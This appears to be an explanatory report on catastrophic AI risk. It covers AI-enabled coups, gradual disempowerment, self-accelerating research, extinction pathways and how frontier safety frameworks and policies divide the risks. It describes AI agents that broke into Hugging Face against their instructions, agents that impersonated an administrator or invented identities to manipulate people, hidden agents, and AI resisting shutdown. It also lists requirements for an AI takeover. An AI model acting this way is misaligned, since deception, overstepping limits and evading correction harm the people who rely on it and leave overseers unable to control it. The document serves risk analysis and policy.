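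A coup can fail because people refuse to take part, and AI could remove this protection by doing their work. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has an independent 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is about 1%. If AI replaces 15 of them, the chance that the other five all obey is about 33%.

In 2025, Tom Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought, a research group, described several ways this could happen. A head of state could have military AI built to obey only him. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty. A company or government could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan the takeover. The plotters would still need machines that can use force, and they would have to succeed before anyone with comparable AI could oppose them.

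Some of these conditions are closer to being met than others. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that AI companies have internal models more powerful than the ones they sell. This gives a few people access to abilities that everyone else lacks. But no government could hold a capital city with machines alone, so plotters would still need soldiers or police. AI may also be too unreliable to help them, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face disregarded their instructions. That kind of unreliability makes a coup that relies on AI harder, though it also makes loss of control more likely.

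Seizing power without broad cooperation requires AI, though dictatorship itself does not. A regime established with AI might also be harder to remove, since machines that reliably obey their rulers would not change sides as soldiers sometimes do.

### Losing influence gradually

Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes the danger that these institutions will have less reason to serve people well if AI can do the work, even if the AI is obedient and nobody is plotting. Something similar already happens with governments that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and often pay less attention to them.

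Suppose taxes on people's work supply 80% of a government's revenue. A strike by every worker would cut off most of that money. If AI later does nearly all the work and taxes on its owners supply 90% of the revenue, the same strike would threaten at most 10%. People would still have the right to strike, but it would no longer give them much power.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing work to AI becomes an existential catastrophe only if people permanently lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. This could happen even if people remained alive and prosperous. It wouldn't happen if they kept the authority to make decisions, alternatives to the AI, and institutions able to reverse the change.

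The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a small example of why people hand work over to AI. Most of the roughly 1,300 records were extremely long, so the three investigators used AI agents to read them. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and people could check only part of it. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used by about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found errors in the analysis and couldn't rule out deliberate deception, but said a similar study would have been infeasible in the time available without AI.

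In that case, people still chose the questions, judged the answers and could have refused to publish. People would lose influence over a whole society only if many institutions made similar choices for years and elections, courts and ownership rights failed to correct them. The example shows how the process could start, but there is no evidence yet that it has become irreversible anywhere.

### AI research that speeds itself up

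AI can help researchers design better AI, which can then help with the next generation. If AI did half of the research instantly and people did the other half at their usual speed, research would go twice as fast. If AI did 90% instantly, it would go ten times as fast. The remaining human work would then limit the speed of research, unless researchers ran short of chips for experiments.

Whether the process keeps accelerating depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. Suppose better AI speeds up research by 50% of its original speed, which leads to a further gain of 25%, then 12.5%, and so on. The total gain approaches 100%, so research ends up about twice as fast and stops accelerating. If each gain were larger than the one before, research would keep speeding up until something else limited it, such as a shortage of electricity.

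*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes the best evidence, a METR study of Anthropic in late 2026. METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. It thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of several possible bottlenecks from the published version. The example with shrinking gains also produces a doubling, so METR's finding doesn't show that the process can sustain itself.

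Faster research could make every other danger in this group more likely, because it would leave less time to discover that a model cheats, to give rivals comparable AI, or to change laws before institutions rely on machines. Sienicki and Sienicki describe this as a gap between what AI can do and what people can control. They caution that the two have no common unit and that a widening gap doesn't by itself prove control is inadequate. A company can still slow down, because its AI runs on chips that people buy and power.

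### Could AI cause human extinction?

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the highest possible threshold, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They set aside whether AI would try to cause extinction and asked only whether it could.

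The team thought nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to cause human extinction. Even if AI launched every warhead, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and widely spread. There are also too few warheads to contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Billions of people might die, but some would probably survive and could rebuild the population.

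Engineered disease was a more plausible route to extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and the researchers thought a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave only 3,000 survivors, a disease would have to spare fewer than one person in two million. The researchers thought a combination of pathogens might come close to that, but AI would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves.

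They also studied geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate. Speeding up ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. To cause extinction this way, AI would have to direct production on that scale without inspectors stopping it.

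Vermeer says that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the aim of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without people.

The last requirement is especially important because the AI would have to keep pursuing survivors after the society that maintained it had collapsed. The study is a useful check on vague claims that a sufficiently intelligent AI could kill everyone. But an AI could take control of a country, or kill hundreds of millions of people, without meeting all four requirements. Extinction doesn't require AI either, as Vermeer acknowledges when he says that people don't need AI's help to destroy themselves.

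### Software without a body

An AI that can't itself fire a weapon, guard a prisoner or repair a power station could still get people to do these things, as a general does by giving orders from an office. The general has legal authority, a payroll and the power to punish, and an AI would have to obtain something that works as well. The common objection that software can't do these things is true of a program on an isolated computer.

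An AI attempting a takeover could try to deceive people into helping it. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes two cases of deception. In one, OpenAI agents exchanging messages on an old German wiki created an account whose name looked almost identical to an administrator's. In the other, agents being tested by the UK's AI Security Institute invented human identities and used them to try to manipulate people. An agent doesn't need human motives to deceive someone, though Moody dislikes the word "rogue" because it treats software as if it were a person. AI can already persuade some people to sign petitions or give money, but getting thousands of people to keep obeying it during a violent takeover would be much harder.

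AI could also act through machines. In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that millions of robots could one day be a software update away from serving a hostile AI. It adds that properly applying existing security practices could reduce the danger. Factories, drones and water systems already run on software, but an attacker can do only what each machine can do. Controlling a pump, for example, would let an AI control a town's water but not repair the pump.

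In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) tested how American officials might respond to AI acting through machines. They ran an exercise four times in which participants played the president's security advisers during a massive cyberattack. About a week into the scenario, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had taken over robots, drones and parts of the water and power supply. Many thought current defences would be insufficient and an effective response might be nearly impossible.

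Their answers suggest that an AI that had spread this far could do harm even without a body. However, the scenario began after the agents had spread, so it didn't test whether they could do so. The players' preferred responses also depended on whom they blamed, and a government that could not identify the attacker might retaliate against the wrong country.

### Power, chips and repairs

AI also depends on machines that people maintain. A blackout lasting weeks could stop a data centre once its backup generators ran out of fuel. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Data-centre equipment also breaks often. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, mostly because of hardware faults. Software handled most of the restarts, but people still had to replace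 broken parts.

Until robots can keep power stations running and make their own replacements, an AI that destroyed society would probably soon destroy itself. Its chips could outlast the power supply by years. If 9% of them failed permanently each year and nobody replaced any, about 39% would still work after ten years. Power stations would stop much sooner without fuel, spare parts and crews.

This dependence gives people some control over AI, but only if they know what to switch off and are willing to do it. In Cotra's scenario, people keep supplying the hidden agents with computing power because they don't know the agents are there. They might also hesitate to shut down systems that hospitals, banks and armies relied on. Christiano also argues that shutting AI down would be harder than it sounds. An AI that resisted correction would therefore have good reason to keep infrastructure running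 and cause little visible damage at first.

### Why necessary does not mean sufficient

These catastrophes require advanced AI, but advanced AI won't necessarily cause them. Proof that AI can break into computers supports one step of a takeover, but it doesn't show that AI could stay hidden, gain physical power or prevent people from recovering.

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of meeting each of RAND's four requirements. The chance of meeting all four is about one in 600 if they are independent, but 20% if an AI that meets one always meets the others. The true chance would probably be between these figures. An AI that is good at persuasion may also be good at hiding, but an AI that can plan doesn't necessarily aim to kill everyone or have a factory that can run without people.

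Experts' estimates differ so much partly because nobody can measure these chances well. Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Vermeer reports that forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 often range from 0 to 10%. These figures do not directly conflict, since people could survive a takeover and developers could take more care than Christiano assumes.

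A catastrophe that requires advanced AI may therefore be limited mainly by something other than the AI's abilities. If an AI could plan a takeover but had no access to weapons or factories, better planning would add little risk. A government that gave the same AI access to both could suddenly and sharply raise the risk.

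## Which risks should be managed at the AI model, and which elsewhere?

A safeguard on an AI model can prevent only harm that involves the model. A model's refusal to help with a weapon may stop a novice, but it won't prevent damage from a storm, a cut cable or an arsonist. A spare power-grid transformer, by contrast, is useful no matter what destroyed the old one. Developers and lawmakers have had to decide which dangers to control at the model, and they disagree most about manipulation.

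### OpenAI's five criteria

In April 2025 OpenAI set five conditions that a risk must meet before the company routinely tests new models for it. The risk must be plausible, severe, measurable in tests and "net new" compared with the tools available in 2021, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to put right.

The "net new" condition includes AI-dependent risks and excludes AI-independent ones. An AI-assisted risk qualifies if AI makes the harm larger, makes it cheaper to cause, or enables people to cause it who previously could not.

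OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It cited the physical barriers to building a bomb and said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. The second reason shows only that OpenAI can't measure the danger, which a government with access to that information could do.

The company wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that many of them needed solutions across society, but it did not say which criterion they failed. It kept its ban on using its products for political campaigning, continued to investigate influence operations, and supported standards for recording where pictures and videos come from.

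*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports mixed reactions to the change. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to test before release. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI fakes, called it a mistake given AI's growing persuasive power. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said it ignored context, because children and people in authoritarian states may be especially vulnerable.

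The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* makes a narrower objection. The framework's first version had a "Critical" level for AI that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and the commentary argues that society could not cope with such a system, even with advance warning. Present AI is far below that level, since it changed opinions only modestly in experiments and most of the effect faded. But a company that no longer tests for persuasion before release may be slow to notice if AI becomes much more persuasive.

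OpenAI has since begun to replace the 2025 framework, in which it said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level in any category. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite in August 2026, after concluding that Astra might have reached that level in hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification on 1 September.

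OpenAI also returned to persuasion in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Harmful manipulation is one of the framework's four categories of risk, and the only one without tiers describing increasingly dangerous abilities. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

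### Google DeepMind's level for manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) took the opposite step in September 2025 by adding a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. These levels mark the point where a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 of the policy, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the manipulation level but labels it exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if this could reasonably be expected to add severe harm compared with a world without generative AI.

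A high score in a persuasion experiment therefore isn't enough to meet the definition. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) connects the level to the company's experiments with more than 10,000 people, in which success on one topic did not predict success on another.

Google DeepMind recommends the same protection against theft for a model that reaches its manipulation level as for one that reaches its weapons or hacking levels. It argues against anything much more costly because manipulation does harm more slowly and society can defend itself. OpenAI gave similar reasons for dropping persuasion from its list of risks, so the companies agree about the danger more than their lists suggest. The practical difference is that Google DeepMind tests models for manipulation before release.

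### The EU code and California's law

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way for companies to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign must assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Goldman and Kahn report that some members of the European Parliament objected to an earlier draft because it made testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary. The harmful manipulation category covers deliberate campaigns more clearly than it covers a chatbot that misleads voters by mistake.

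California's SB 53 has no category for manipulation, and it counts cyberattacks only when AI acts without meaningful human oversight. A hacker who used AI to write tools but directed a grid attack personally would seem to fall outside the definition, even if the blackout killed thousands. That is a large omission, because in the clearest case so far of AI use against industrial equipment, human hackers ran AI-generated scripts. The law mainly requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act uses the same damage thresholds as SB 53, according to Anterola and colleagues.

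| Risk | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Biological and chemical tracked, nuclear under research | Covered | Covered | Expert-level help |
| Hacking | Tracked | Covered | Covered | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Manipulation | Not tracked | Exploratory level | Covered | No category |
| Loss of control | Self-improvement tracked, related abilities under research | Levels for stealth and for AI research | Covered | Evading the developer's or user's control |

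Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, because the company first put off setting one and then dropped the category in February 2026, though it still tests its models' hacking ability.

None of these documents deals with storms, faulty updates or trees touching power lines. They were not meant to, but a government that relied on them alone would leave the causes of nearly every large blackout on record unaddressed.

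### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from AI to harm into five stages: someone develops an ability, it spreads to users, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Controls on AI models act on the first two stages. Adaptation covers everything society can do about the last three without changing the AI.

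They call the three kinds of adaptation avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, for example through a credible threat of punishment. Defence stops dangerous use from succeeding. Remedy limits the damage after dangerous use has succeeded. The table gives some of their examples.

| | Election manipulation | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make interference a crime, check that social media users are human | Agree internationally on bringing attackers to justice, detect intrusions better |
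| Defence | Warn the public, label where content came from | Use AI to defend networks, share warnings |
| Remedy | Investigate openly, rerun the election in extreme cases | Build in spare capacity, plan rapid repairs, compensate victims |

Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and don't claim that each does more good than harm. Romania's decision to annul the first round of its 2024 presidential election was among the most drastic remedies. It let people vote again, but it also cancelled the result of millions of votes.

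Remedies work against many causes at once. Suppose that, on average, storms and accidents cause a blackout of 700 million person-days once a century, and attacks that depend on AI cause one of the same size every two centuries. The expected loss is 10.5 million person-days a year. Perfect safeguards on every AI model would reduce it to 7 million. Restoring power twice as fast after any blackout would reduce it to 5.25 million, and would not require knowing the cause.

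The comparison reverses when AI accounts for most of the risk or when recovery is impossible. Nobody can rerun an election after a regime has abolished elections, or remedy anything after human extinction, so protection against those outcomes has to work at an earlier stage.

### Measures at the model

Model safeguards are most useful where AI supplies an ability that an attacker lacks and can't easily get elsewhere. On present evidence, that means hacking and the specialised knowledge needed for biological weapons. One such safeguard is staged access, in which a developer gives a new model to a few trusted users before releasing it widely. The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google at first released Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts and gave the US government early access.

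Loss of control calls for different model-level measures because the danger comes from the AI, not its user. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company changed its training after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and behind several layers of isolation. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they should not be able to reach. These tests can reveal weaknesses, but they would miss any that the models found and did not report.

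OpenAI also monitors models as they work and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that this adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI was not running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. If a company uses a safeguard only on models it already considers dangerous, the safeguard depends on that judgement being right.

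### Measures in the world

Other limiting factors, such as access to materials for biological weapons, lie outside the model. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify who is buying. These checks work whether the customer learned the biology from a chatbot, a textbook or a university. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biological risk study expected that screening and stronger protections on AI models would together remove most of the extra danger from AI.

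Screening has gaps, because a buyer can look for a company that doesn't do it. AI can also make screening less reliable. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI could redesign known toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. After the makers updated their software, it caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. It still missed about 3%, which is one reason to check customers as well as sequences.

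The most useful way to protect power grids is to make long blackouts shorter. Spare transformers do this if they are close enough and fit the site. In a 2012 test, the US government and its partners moved three prototype emergency transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them running in less than a week, instead of a year or more. A few spares wouldn't be enough if an attack or a solar storm destroyed hundreds of transformers.

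Keeping control systems separate from office networks protects mainly against hackers and may not stop a faulty software update. Manual operation also helps after a faulty update, as long as the utility keeps enough trained staff.

Telecommunications need backup power and a second network that doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. In 2020 California's utilities regulator ordered mobile companies to provide 72 hours of backup power in areas at high risk of wildfire. Masts with that much backup could have kept working throughout the 2025 blackout in Spain, provided the core network also kept running. Backup power would not have helped Rogers or Optus customers, who needed their phones to switch to a rival network.

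Social media companies can do more than AI developers about manipulation through fake accounts, but not about manipulation by an AI adviser with hundreds of millions of users. Outside researchers would need access to the adviser to check what it tells people.

### Using AI for defence

AI can strengthen defences as well as threaten them. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic has let a small number of trusted organisations use Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers discover them. OpenAI plans to loosen restrictions on hacking work for defenders through its Daybreak programme. Google's equivalent is the Fairwind Program, part of the trusted-access measures in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

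Developers themselves reported most of the published successes. Google says early testers used Argon to find a flaw in software used by hospitals around the world, and that other advanced models had missed the flaw, which exposed personal information. The claim is believable because the UK's AI Security Institute has independently confirmed that such models can break into simulated networks. But the institute tested the models' ability to attack, so its results don't show that defenders have become safer.

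A good independent test would count how many systems remain open to attack, not how many flaws the AI finds. Suppose AI finds 1,000 flaws in equipment that utilities use, and the utilities repair 300 before attackers learn of them. Those repairs help, but if publishing the findings alerts attackers to the other 700 flaws, the utilities could be worse off for a time. Repairs also carry risks, as the NSA found in November 2026.

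### Open models and slow infrastructure

Controls on AI models become less effective as more organisations learn to build such models. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that applied to every model above a fixed level of ability would eventually cover thousands of small developers.

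Open models are even harder to control, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards cheaply. Anterola and colleagues represent this by multiplying the expected harm by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The number is 1 for public access through the developer's own service, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for open weights. Nobody has measured these multipliers well, but with invented values of 0.1 for restricted access and 1.5 for open weights, a model that would add $10 billion of harm a year through a public service would add $1 billion under restricted access and $15 billion as an open model.

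One company's caution can also lose its effect if a rival releases a similar model. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards in that case only if this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its protections remain stronger than the rival's. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The framework's conditions restrain OpenAI somewhat, but the company itself judges whether it has met them.

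Staged access is therefore mainly a way to gain time. If open models match a restricted one after nine months, defenders have nine months to prepare. That is long enough to repair much ordinary software, but it may be too short for a power company that updates its control systems once a year. It is certainly too short to order and receive large transformers and train crews to install them.

Infrastructure also changes slowly because the company that pays for protection receives only part of the benefit. A utility that buys a spare transformer for $10 million may never use it, while the losses from a long blackout would fall mostly on its customers. Regulators can require the purchase or let utilities recover the cost through electricity bills, but customers then pay for a benefit that most of them will never see. Storms and accidents already justify some of this work, so it makes sense to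 begin before anyone can show that AI has made a large attack likely.

### Forecasts that compare the causes

Governments need estimates on the same scale to decide how much to spend on each danger. The 2022 Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament produced median estimates of the chance that each of several causes would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100.

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
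|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Engineered disease | 0.8% | 3% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% |

Superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI, while AI had the highest figure among the specialists. Superforecasters and specialists disagreed most about AI, where the specialists' figure was nearly six times as high. But each figure in the last column came from a different group of specialists, and people may choose to study a danger because they think it is serious.

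The order also depends on the threshold. For human extinction by 2100, the superforecasters gave AI a 0.38% chance and nuclear weapons 0.074%, so AI moved from second place to first. A nuclear war could kill a tenth of humanity and still leave billions of survivors. The philosopher Toby Ord ranked the risks similarly in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following century at one in ten for AI, one in thirty for engineered pandemics and one in a thousand for nuclear war.

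Both sets of estimates predate today's AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey is more recent, but its median expert's estimate of AI's share of the risk was more than twice as high in the rapid scenario for AI progress as in the slow one. The rows also don't separate the causes cleanly, because a pandemic that somebody caused with AI's help could belong under two headings. The tournament's comparison has no row for power failures or mass manipulation, which would rarely kill a tenth of humanity without causing something worse.

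Even a perfect ranking of risks by size wouldn't settle where to spend money, because a large risk may be hard to reduce. By the superforecasters' estimates, a measure that removed 5% of the nuclear risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. A measure that removed 20% of the AI risk would lower it by about 0.4 points, although the AI risk is half as large.
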